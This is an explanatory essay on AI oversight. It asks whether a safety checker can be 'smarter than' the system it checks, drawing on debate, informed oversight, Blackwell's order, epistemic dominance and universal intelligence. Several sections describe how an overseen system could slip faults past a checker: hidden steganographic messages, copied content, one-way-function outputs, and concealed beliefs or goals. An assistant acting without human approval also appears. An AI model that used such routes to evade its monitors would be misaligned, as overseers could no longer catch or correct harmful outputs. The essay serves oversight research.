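# When one AI system counts as "smarter than" another, and whether a safety checker can outrank the system it oversees

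## What is being claimed when a checker is called smarter than the system it checks

AI oversight means judging an AI's outputs to catch wrong or dangerous ones before they do harm. People did most of this work at first, but AI systems now produce more than people can read, and in some fields more than they can understand, so researchers and companies have handed part of the judging to other AI systems. The *system* is the AI whose outputs need judging, and the *checker* is the AI that judges them for safety. Papers also call the system the agent, the policy or the prover, and the checker the overseer, the judge, the monitor or the guardrail. Arguments that this arrangement is safe often rely on a claim about which of the two is smarter, but that claim has no single meaning.

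Code review is the everyday case. Traditionally, a second programmer checks each proposed change, called a pull request, for mistakes before it goes into a shared program. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue for automating the reading of code as well as the writing, because the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows what people can oversee thoroughly and nobody can assume that the systems writing it are trustworthy or correct. In a presentation with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described an AI reviewer that reads every pull request inside the company. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar tool, a team of AI agents that reads nearly every pull request at a firm where code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year.

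At OpenAI, the code's writer and its reviewer are the same model, Codex, so any test of the model alone would score them equally. But Trębacz found that reviews improved significantly when the reviewer could look through the whole codebase and not only the changed lines. Anthropic's reviewer puts in more effort, with several agents working on each change, and the company built it to favor depth over speed. Either advantage could determine whether a bug gets through, though neither is what most people mean by "smarter".

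According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic reported that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool in use. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, the tool raised issues 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5 issues. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That last figure shows how often the tool is right when it raises an issue, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed, which matters more for a safety checker.

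### Which party the safety plans put ahead

Engineers can usually fix a missed bug later. Plans for overseeing much more capable AI leave less room to correct mistakes, so it matters more whether the checker is smarter than the system it checks. The plans disagree about which of the two ranks higher.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a training method in which the judging party is the stronger one. A human breaks a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of the AI answer those, and the human combines the answers. The AI then learns to reproduce what the whole team produced, which improves each copy and therefore the next team. At each point in training, the team is "modestly smarter than X working on its own", where X is a single copy. In that paper, the team supplies training examples.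 *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team also acts as a checker, inspecting the model at intervals during training. Both versions depend on a human and several copies solving problems better than one copy can. The experiments give limited support for this because they covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of the human. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments shed no light on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

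An earlier account of Christiano's thinking reverses the ranking. Davey (2016), in *Supervising AI Growth*, describes a less capable "System 1" that evaluates a more capable "System 2", which would in turn help people train a System 3. Davey gives the example of an amateur chess player trying to understand a better player's move. A few minutes won't be enough, but in a few hours the amateur can work through the alternatives and may come to understand that move quite well, while still being the weaker player. This account is fairly easy to reconcile with the 2018 paper, because Davey compares one copy of each AI, whereas the 2018 paper compares a single copy with a whole team.

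In scalable oversight, the checker is by definition the weaker party. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, including nested oversight, where each supervised model supervises the next. Bowman and colleagues also ran a small trial in which human checkers answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

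In that trial, five people worked on each of two question sets, and on each set one person did far better without help than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on specialised exam questions and 89% against 49% on timed reading comprehension. Both outscored the model. The researchers left these two people out of the results because the design called for checkers who lacked something the model could supply. That was reasonable for the experiment, but it means the claim that the model was ahead of the humans holds only for the people who were kept in.

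Sources differ on how far scalable oversight is used outside the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, while Trębacz presents OpenAI's code reviewer as a working example of scalable oversight. The most likely explanation is that *Comprehension Audits* reserves the term for formal protocols, such as staged debates between AIs.

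Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a guardrail "must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", because otherwise the agent might easily get around it. They propose using a "Scientist AI" as the guardrail. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it would pursue no goals and would only estimate how probable various statements are. Since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous, it would first set out the plausible readings of a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that the agent's proposed action breaks at least one of those readings, and an estimate above a set threshold would block the action.

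Bengio and colleagues give no test for that requirement. They come closest to a definition when they split agency into three ingredients: intelligence (gaining knowledge and reasoning with it), goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to a system). Presumably the guardrail has to match the agent only in intelligence. A test that scored both on goals achieved would rank the guardrail below the agent however good its judgement, because the guardrail has no goals. In the short term, the guardrail would be an existing frontier model with extra training, so an agent built on a stronger model would already violate the requirement. Even if the guardrail did match the agent, Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

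Google DeepMind's plan involves more than one ranking of checker against system. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap between overseer and system widens. They propose amplified oversight, a family of methods that aim to make a human's feedback as good as if that human understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. This is a form of informed oversight, the problem of judging an output well when the system may know things about it that the checker does not. Shah and colleagues favour debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. For example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a contract several thousand pages long, but once a second AI has pointed to a possible fault in a few lines,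 a person can quickly decide whether it is real. The debaters are equals, and the judge, who is weaker than both, needs only enough ability to recognise a flaw that one of them has found.

Debate takes too many resources to run on every action, though. For routine training and monitoring, Shah and colleagues would use AI judges that take fewer resources to run, and they expect these judges to be typically weaker than the systems they oversee. The judges need to estimate their own uncertainty well so that they pass hard cases to a more intensive check. Because a stronger procedure backs up the weak checker, a single statement about which system is smarter would misdescribe the arrangement.

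### What "smarter" bundles together

The claim is unclear partly because "smarter" can mean different things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could far exceed a human one. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing one. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its reasoning is vastly better. Bostrom expected that each form could eventually build the others, but he saw no clear ranking of what they could do directly.

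The same division applies on a smaller scale to the code reviewer. Running it on faster chips increases its speed, and Anthropic's team of agents is a collective gain. A new model has gained in quality if it notices a kind of flaw that its predecessor would have missed however long it read. An overseer can buy speed and collective gains with more hardware or more copies, and can therefore give them to the checker while withholding them from the system it checks. Quality is harder to provide selectively in this way, and people who worry about overseeing very advanced AI tend to worry about quality most.

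*Advanced safety* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) breaks "smarter" down further, listing conditions that a safety method should withstand if it is to work on an AI much smarter than the people developing it. The AI may know more than they do or have better probability estimates. It may learn facts that are new to them, search a larger space of strategies than they can consider, or run into problems they did not foresee in detail. It may gain power quickly, or have more cognitive power than it had during testing. In the most extreme case, it may use strategies that would make no sense to people even if explained in advance.

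A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting another. It might know more chemistry than its checker and still search a smaller space of plans. Gaining power quickly is about pace, and "more cognitive power than under testing" compares the AI with its own earlier state, so neither item compares the system with its overseer. The items also call for different remedies. Access to the system's sources may close the gap if the system merely knows a fact that the checker lacks, but more access won't help much if the system's strategy would make no sense to the checker even when explained.

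Experiments on debate suggest that the kind of gap between the judge and the debaters can change the result. Shah and colleagues explain that researchers have had to imitate the gap between a human judge and a superhuman AI, either by hiding information from the judge or by using a less capable model as the judge. Hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while a real gap would probably include reasoning and persuasiveness as well. A weaker model may be too poor at following arguments to judge a debate at all. Debate had given promising results in some experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. A summary of this work therefore needs to specify what the judge was weaker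 in.

### Total and partial orders

Mathematicians call a ranking a *total order* if it covers every pair of items, as height does with people (setting ties aside), and a *partial order* if some pairs have no ranking because each item is ahead in some respect. In an invented example, testers plant 100 memory errors and 100 faulty permission checks in a body of code, then count how many of each kind are found by three AI systems.

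| System | Memory errors found | Faulty permission checks found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 95 |

A finds more memory errors and more faulty permission checks than B, so A is ahead of B under any sensible reading. A and C can't be ranked this way, because A finds more memory errors than C but fewer faulty permission checks. B and C can't be ranked this way either.

Taking a weighted average turns this into a total order, but the order depends on the weights. Let *w* be the weight on memory errors and 1 − *w* the weight on permission checks. A scores 80 + 10*w*, B scores 60 + 10*w*, and C scores 95 − 35*w*. A always ranks above B, but C ranks first when *w* is below 1/3, second when it is between 1/3 and 7/9, and last when it is above 7/9.

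With equal weights, C scores lower than A, so someone who wanted a checker smarter than A would reject C. If the worry about A's code is faulty permission checks, rejecting C would be a mistake, because C finds more of those than A does.

Adding measures makes it less likely that one system leads on all of them. If scores on different measures were unrelated and ties never occurred, the chance that one of two similar systems leads on all *k* measures would be 2 × (1/2)^*k*, which is one half with two measures and about one in 500 with ten. Real abilities tend to rise together, so the actual chance is higher, but a lead on every measure is still not guaranteed.

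Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, calls an AI superintelligent if it outperforms every human on every cognitive problem. Read literally, this is too strict, as the page partly concedes, because nothing can outperform humans at a simple game they already play perfectly. The page gives no neat definition of "advanced" AI in general, because an AI can be powerful in many separate ways. A commenter objects that the page seems to alternate between treating extremely powerful AIs as the ones to worry about and placing most of the key difficulties at intermediate levels, where AI systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter wants control methods that work across a wide range of capability levels. Today's systems are at the intermediate levels, where the order is only partial.

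Formal work on oversight still often assumes a total order. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a judge hears from two AI consultants, and a single number, κ, represents the capability of each of the three. The probability that a party answers correctly on its own is *f*(κ), where *f* is the same increasing function for all three. The weaker version of the assumption places the judge's κ below that of at least one consultant, and the stronger version places it below both. Using one number does little harm on a fixed pool of questions, because the parties can be ranked by their overall accuracy on that pool. But the setup cannot represent a judge like C, which is weaker overall but better on the questions that matter, and a judge's rank on one pool may not hold on another.

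A claim that a checker is smarter than a system is complete only if it names the measure, the resources each side gets, the tasks, and what the checker must detect. For the code reviewer, a complete claim might be that, given an hour per change and access to the whole repository, it finds a larger share of the security flaws planted in changes to payment software than the writing model finds in its own work in ten minutes. A test could show that claim to be false. The published plans include only some of these parts. Christiano and colleagues specify the resources, a human and several copies against one copy, but say little about detection. Bengio and colleagues specify that the guardrail must detect a breach of any plausible reading of the safety rule, but they give no measure for "at least as cognitively capable" and don't specify either side's resources. The next sections take these parts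 in turn, beginning with what the checker must detect.

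## Stating what the checker has to know about an output

A checker that beats a system at almost everything can still fail at informed oversight if it lacks one fact that the system has. Christiano, who named the problem in 2016, was considering training in which the checker scores each output and the system learns to produce outputs that score well. This training doesn't discourage a fault that the checker can't see, and will favour the fault if it makes the output look better.

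### When knowing more is enough

Christiano also described an ideal case in which the problem doesn't arise. Both parties are perfect Bayesians who start from the same probabilities. They update correctly on whatever they observe and work out every consequence of what they know without using any time or computing power. The checker knows everything the system knows, and something more.

Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The system has learned only that it is in world 1 or world 2, and the checker has learned which. Action *a* is worth 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, while action *b* is worth 0.6 in both. A system that maximizes expected value would choose *b*, because *a* has an expected value of only 0.5. A system that maximizes only its expected score from the checker would also choose *b*. The checker will score *a* at 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, but the system can't tell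 which of these worlds it is in, so it expects a score of 0.5 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Write *V* for the value of an action, *S* for what the system knows and *K* for what the checker knows. The checker's score is its own expectation of the value, 𝔼[*V* | *K*]. If *K* includes everything in *S*, then by a standard rule of probability

𝔼[ 𝔼[*V* | *K*] | *S* ] = 𝔼[*V* | *S*].

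The left side is the score the system expects for an action, and the right side is the value it expects from that action. They are equal for every action, so seeking approval and seeking value lead to the same choice. The checker can still be wrong about an action, as long as the system cannot predict the mistake.

If the two parties swap what they know, the system knows which world it is in, and the checker knows only that it is world 1 or world 2. If the value of *b* is also lowered to 0.4, the checker scores *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.4. In world 2, the system knows that *a* is worthless, but *a* still gets the higher score because the checker, which reasons as well as it did before, doesn't know which world it is in.

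*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, requires the checker's score to be an estimate of the output's value that is *efficient* relative to the system. Roughly, this means the system can't predict which way the score will be off. It can't in the original version of the example, but in the swapped version the system knows in world 2 that the checker overrates *a* by 0.5.

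### Arguments the checker has not found

No real system works out every consequence of what it knows. It searches, and two systems searching with the same data can find different things. So jessicat holds that oversight can fail even when the checker is smarter than the system, since the system may have thoughts while choosing its output that the checker never has.

Christiano's example was plagiarism. Suppose a checker must ensure that stories are original, and the system copies one from an obscure book. The system needs to know only that book, but the checker has to rule out every book the system could have copied. A checker that is a better critic and a faster reader than the system could still miss the copying. A searchable library would quickly expose a word-for-word copy but would be much less useful for detecting a borrowed plot.

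The wiki entry gives cleaner examples. In one, the system has to fill in part of a Sudoku, and its answer is good if someone could complete the rest of the grid. The system finds a full solution and submits part of it. The checker can solve the puzzle too, but the puzzle has many solutions, and most of the ones the checker finds don't match the submitted part. (An ordinary newspaper Sudoku has one solution, so the example needs a large grid with few starting numbers.) The checker would have to find a solution that does match, which may be a harder search than the system's.

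Another example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and very hard to run backwards. The usual candidate is SHA-256, which turns any string into 256 bits. Suppose an output is good if it is what SHA-256 produces from the digits 111 followed by some short string *x*. The system can make a good output at once by picking an *x*, but the checker sees only the 256 bits. If *x* is 100 bits long, a checker that tried a trillion strings a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. A checker a thousand times faster would still need about 40 million years, so even a very large advantage in speed isn't enough.

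jessicat then reverses the rule, so that an output is good only if it does *not* come from 111 and a short string. An honest system picks 256 bits at random. A dishonest one picks an *x* and runs the function, and the checker can't tell the two results apart. Pictures raise the same difficulty if the checker wants pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the pixels (the practice of hiding messages this way is called steganography). A checker that can't detect the messages must give every cat picture the same score. If that score is low, honest pictures earn nothing, and if it is high, pictures with messages earn as much as honest ones.

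### Proof that an output is good, and proof that it is bad

These examples differ in whether the system could settle the matter by showing the checker something short.

| What the checker wants | What would settle the question | Which system holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A partial Sudoku that someone can complete | The full grid | One with a good output |
| Bits that come from 111 and a short string | The string | One with a good output |
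| An original story | The book it came from | One with a bad output |
| A cat picture with no hidden message | The message and how to read it | One with a bad output |
| Bits that do not come from 111 and a short string | The string | One with a bad output |

The top two rows are easy to deal with because the checker can refuse to give credit without the full grid or the string. A system with a good output will then hand it over, and checking it takes far less work than finding it. In the other three rows, a system with a good output has no short way to show that a story has no source or that a picture has no message. Only a system with a bad output has decisive evidence, and it would be worse off revealing that evidence.

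Many safety questions belong with the bottom three rows. Someone who has put a backdoor into a program can point to the line that contains it, but no single line shows that a program is clean. For some properties of some programs, one can write a proof of absence that a computer can check, which moves the question into the top group. Most outputs will have evidence on both sides, and the difficulty is getting the system to produce the evidence against itself.

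Debate, which Shah and colleagues favour, gives that job to a second copy of the system. This should work when a fresh search would find the flaw, as it might in a badly drafted contract. It wouldn't work for the one-way function unless the second copy also had access to the first copy's reasoning, because a copy given only the 256 bits is no better placed than the checker to find the flaw.

### Blackwell's order

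The Bayesian case needed a checker whose knowledge includes the system's. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gives statisticians a more general way to say that one party is better informed than another. It uses "experiment" for any source of information whose reading depends, perhaps with some randomness, on the true state of the world. One source is more informative than another if, in every possible decision problem, a person acting on it can achieve anything they could achieve by acting on the other.

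A second definition ranks one source above another if adding noise to the first source's readings is enough to produce the second's, just as anyone with a sharp photograph can make a blurred copy. In the example of the four worlds, the checker could reproduce the system's knowledge by forgetting whether it was in world 1 or world 2, so the checker ranks higher. Blackwell proved in 1951 that the two definitions agree when the world has two possible states, but left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) reports that two other statisticians, Sherman and Stein, had proved the general case for sources with finitely many readings, and gives a new proof without that limit.

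This order is partial, and having more information isn't enough to rank higher in it. Suppose someone tosses three coins. The system sees the first coin and the checker sees the other two. The checker has twice as much information, but neither can work out what the other saw, so neither ranks above the other. If the safety of an output depends only on the first coin, the checker's extra information doesn't help it judge that output.

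When a question has two answers, such as whether an output is dangerous, Blackwell's order compares sources of information by their rates of false alarms and misses. According to Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, one source ranks above another if, for every test based on the second, some test based on the first does at least as well on both rates. Suppose one alarm flags 90% of dangerous outputs and 20% of harmless ones, and a second flags 60% of dangerous outputs and 2% of harmless ones. Randomly ignoring nine in ten of the first alarm's warnings would lower its false alarm rate to 2%, but it would then catch only 9% of dangerous outputs. Adding random flags to the second alarm until it caught 90% of dangerous outputs would raise its false alarm rate above 75%. Neither alarm can match the other on both rates,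 so Blackwell's order doesn't rank them.

Mu and colleagues describe the order as demanding, and they study what happens when each source supplies many independent readings. In one example, they compare a graded reading with a yes/no signal for telling which of two equally likely states holds. After one reading, the yes/no signal gives the right answer 56.5% of the time and the graded reading 56.25%. But the graded reading occasionally provides stronger evidence than the yes/no signal ever does, so the order ranks neither above the other. With enough readings of each, the graded source ranks higher. A checker could therefore outrank a system's own knowledge over a large batch of similar outputs without outranking it on any one of them. This would help in estimating how often the system cheats, but not in stopping a single catastrophic output.

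The philosopher Alexander Pruss connects the order to accuracy. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they hold. As Pruss (2025) restates Blackwell's result, one source is at least as good as another for a set of questions if forecasts based on it have expected scores at least as high under every proper scoring rule. This advantage holds on average, so a better-informed party can still do worse on a particular occasion.

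*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) uses Blackwell's order to study when an AI system should defer to a person. In the game, an AI assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or block the action. The assistant and the human share the same payoff but see different things. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, then in at least one of the best joint strategies the assistant always waits. This is the Bayesian case again, with a human as the checker.

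The result fails when each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, the human knows whether a computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code for deleting some files suits version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
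| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Blocking the code gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits, the human should block on 1.0 and approve on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, which Garber and colleagues prove is the best they can do. If the human could also see which code the assistant had written, always waiting would give an average payoff of 2.

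Garber and colleagues show that a better-informed human does not always make the assistant wait more. More information, in an extension of Blackwell's sense, never lowers the best payoff, but in some games the assistant has reason to wait less when the human is better informed, and in others it waits less when it is less informed itself. Waiting is guaranteed to be optimal when the checker knows everything the system knows, but not when the checker knows only most of it. The model also assumes that the system shares the human's goals. A system with other goals would have further reasons to avoid a check.

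### Epistemic dominance

Blackwell's order compares what two parties observe and assumes that both reason perfectly from it. Under that assumption, the one-way function poses no difficulty. The checker has the 256 bits and the definition of the function, which together determine the answer, so a perfect reasoner in the checker's position would already know it. Comparing a real checker with a real system therefore means comparing the beliefs they actually reach from what they observe.

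Christiano (2019) attempts to state what the checker has to know in *Towards formalizing universality*. The simplest idea is to call one set of beliefs better informed than another if it is more accurate about every quantity, but no realistic checker could meet that standard. Even learning a true fact makes some beliefs less accurate. In the four-worlds example, suppose the true world is world 2 and someone learns that it is either world 1 or world 2. Their probability for world 1, which is not the true world, rises from a quarter to a half.

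Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the point of view of an observer. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the checker's and 𝔼² for the system's. The checker *epistemically dominates* the system, as judged by the observer, if for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[ 𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ].

Whatever the observer learns about the beliefs of the checker and the system, its best estimate of *X* is its best estimate of the checker's estimate of *X*. For example, if the observer learns that the checker puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% and the system puts it at 90%, then under dominance the observer also puts it at 10%, because it trusts the checker to have already taken account of anything useful behind the system's 90%. Dominance requires trust, not proof, unlike endorsement, in which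 one party knows another's code and knows that everything the other asserts is true.

Dominance would restore the result from the Bayesian case. Suppose the checker's score for an output is the value it expects the output to have, and the system picks *a* over *b* because *a* scores higher. An observer who trusts the checker in this way must also expect more value from *a* than from *b*, even after learning what the system believes.

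It also matters how a party arrived at its beliefs. One program might contain a lucky guess typed in by its programmer, while another reaches the same answer through a long calculation. Christiano points out that an observer could reasonably trust the calculation and not the guess. A system may also beat its checker by luck, by assuming something that the checker finds silly but that turns out to be true. Dominance doesn't rule this out, but means only that the observer has no reason to expect it.

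Because dominance depends on an observer's point of view, the checker has to know every fact that the observer knows. If the observer thinks of a random number and tells nobody, no checker dominates anything from that observer's point of view. A commenter suggested requiring only that, once the observer knows the checker's estimate of *X*, learning more about the checker's or the system's beliefs would not help the observer estimate *X*. A reply showed that this weaker condition also fails. Suppose the checker and the system both know two hard-to-estimate quantities, and the observer's private number determines which of them *X* refers to. The checker can only average the two. The observer knows which one counts, and would learn more from the checker's belief about that quantity than from its belief about *X*.

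Christiano accepts that this limits what anyone could conclude. Engineers at Google might establish, by their own judgement, that an AI serves its users well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree. Another approach is to judge from the position of someone who knows less, such as someone with little chemistry. The commenter saw no reason to trust a judgement made from a less informed position than one's own. Christiano replied that a guarantee that held for someone ignorant of chemistry would still be fairly reassuring, but agreed that needing one is a sign of a deficient definition. The commenter seems right to press the point, because such a guarantee could miss a chemical hazard.

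The definition also has to say what a system believes, and a system that hides something won't reveal all its beliefs when asked. Christiano takes the checker's beliefs to be whatever it answers when asked, but allows any reasonable way of reading beliefs into the system it oversees. For example, if a chess program's moves make sense only if it expects Black to win a certain line, that expectation may count as a belief. The checker has to dominate the beliefs that every such reading produces. Christiano defines "reasonable" only informally. The main idea is that the reading mustn't itself work out the answer, so a program that always answers "yes" doesn't count as knowing a theorem merely because "yes" is the right answer.

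No fixed checker could dominate every system, since there is always a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore writes *A*[*C*] for the checker *A* assigned to a computation *C*, and calls *A* "ascription universal" if *A*[*C*] dominates *C* for every *C*. In the idealised version, the checker's resources depend only on how complex *C* is. In the practical version, the checker can also use *C* itself as a hint, for example through a debate whose participants share the system's internal values throughout its training. The aim is a checker only slightly more powerful than the system it is assigned to. By this standard, a checker counts as "smarter" only relative to its assigned system, and it may fail to meet the standard for that system's successor.

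### Letting the checker see the reasoning

If the problem is that the system has thoughts the checker lacks, one remedy jessicat describes is to give the checker the system's thought process along with its output, so that it can use all the information the system used. The checker would see the full grid in the Sudoku example and the string *x* in the one-way function example. But it must understand something about how the system's mind is built, and jessicat would prefer a method that assumed less. Another idea, for the reversed version of the one-way function example, is to make the system choose its bits by a provably random procedure, but this doesn't seem to carry over to very different problems.

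Christiano doubted that the remedy would always be available. If a system looks up artworks in an external memory while it paints, the checker can see which ones it looked at. If training stored the artworks in the network's weights, there may be no such record, and the checker would need new techniques to recover the information. He was unsure whether any general method exists and acknowledged that delegation may have inherent limits.

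He also distinguished seeing everything from understanding it. A checker that guards a computer network could observe every bit that crosses the network and still not recognise an attack. Christiano argued against the precaution of rejecting any output the checker doesn't understand, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a system that had to avoid them would lose out to less cautious rivals. Nearly any action also has some consequences that the checker understands and some that it doesn't, so outputs can't be neatly divided on that basis.

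*Towards formalizing universality* works through some kinds of reasoning that a checker might have to follow. In the easiest case, a program predicts well by making short deductions from a few general rules. A checker that can see the training data can confirm that the rules explain it and follow the same deductions. In a much harder case, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading its forecast off one entry. The other entries amount to beliefs about other events, but they are unlabeled. A good forecasting record is a reason to trust the one entry that people can test. To dominate the program, the checker would have to work out what the other entries refer to and whether to believe them.

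Christiano hoped that finding those labels wouldn't be much harder than finding the program, though he called this discussion speculative. He also expected that an argument for why such a program works might be much harder to find than the program, and that a version of the argument people could follow might be much longer. He thought none of the checkers he listed was likely to be universal without further mechanisms, and he worried most about opaque programs that simply work. Access to the reasoning would help least with these programs. Current AI systems, whose abilities come from training a network rather than from written rules, look a lot like them.

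Instead of reading the system's thoughts, the checker could reward it for explaining itself. Christiano considered a reward that adds the checker's score for an action to how much the checker learns about the action from the explanation. These two parts can conflict. When an honest explanation would lower the score, the system may earn more by saying nothing, or by choosing actions that are easy to explain but not especially good.

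William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes a way to remove the conflict. The checker scores each action before reading the accompanying explanation, using all earlier explanations, and it rewards an explanation only if it adds new information. A system that finds a deceptive trick therefore earns the most by using it and explaining it. If the system tries the trick again, the checker recognises it and rewards neither the action nor the explanation. Each action counts as a separate episode in training, so the system gains nothing by holding an explanation back.

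The scheme lets every kind of deception succeed at least once. That is tolerable in training, where people can discard the output, but not where one success does lasting damage. Saunders lists other weaknesses. Training becomes harder because each kind of explanation earns its reward only once. A system may learn to carry out a trick before it learns to explain it, and until it can explain it, nobody can detect that anything is wrong. If a trick has no explanation that carries over to similar cases, the scheme doesn't help.

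Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* is a separate proposal that combines rare detection with large penalties. The checker draws a piece of advice from a set that always contains at least one piece that would expose the concealment. If the chance of drawing a useful piece is one in a thousand, the checker makes the penalty a thousand times larger to keep the expected penalty the same. This requires an estimate of the chance of detection and a system that correctly takes account of penalties it has hardly ever received. For the one-way function with a 100-bit string, a random guess would expose the system about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so the penalty would have to be about 10³⁰ times its normal size. It would almost certainly never occur during training.

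## Ranking two systems by general problem-solving: the mathematical definition

Epistemic dominance compares a checker with the one system it oversees. People who call one AI smarter than another usually mean, more broadly, that it is better at solving problems in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the best-known mathematical definition of this idea. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defined each part mathematically.

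An agent here is anything that acts, so a checker and the system it oversees are both agents. An environment is whatever the agent acts on. On each turn, the environment produces an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and payouts are the environment. With fair coins, it is best to guess one head every time, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The rewards define the agent's goal, so nobody has to specify it separately.

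### The formula

The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = ∑ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that pays out at most 1 in total.
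- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed all-purpose computer called the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of program halves it.

E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 would answer 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that prefer simple explanations.

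IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. That is reasonable for a measure of generality, but a checker built only to find security flaws would score badly for the same reason, however good it was at finding them.

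Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs as environments, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also addresses this problem, since the original formula is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. Published capability indexes also combine results from a finite list of tests.

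### Three environments

A finite list of three environments makes the effect of the weights easy to see. Suppose a checker and a system earn these invented scores.

| Environment | Checker | System |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a delivery route | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Playing a card game | 0.7 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, the system leads by 0.683 to 0.667. Changing only the weights, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, puts the checker ahead by 0.725 to 0.6625.

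Universal intelligence has the same weakness, because its weights depend on the reference machine. A reference machine is much like a programming language, and a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. If the shortest program for route planning on one machine is one bit long and the other two environments need two bits each, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the checker scores higher. (Real programs would be far longer.) If flaw-finding has the one-bit program on a second machine and the other two need two bits each, the system scores higher, with 0.7125 to the checker's 0.6.

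Switching machines can change the weights only by a limited amount. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so the switch changes K by at most the length of that program. But even a 20-bit translator allows a weight to rise or fall by a factor of about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the right choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on whichever single environment one chooses.

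Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, prove that, under mild conditions, any weighted average of this kind equals performance in a single environment, up to a constant factor. That environment behaves like one of the original environments, chosen at random at the start with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the agent isn't told which one. So even a "general" score is a score on a single test set by the choice of weights.

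### What a bad reference machine can do

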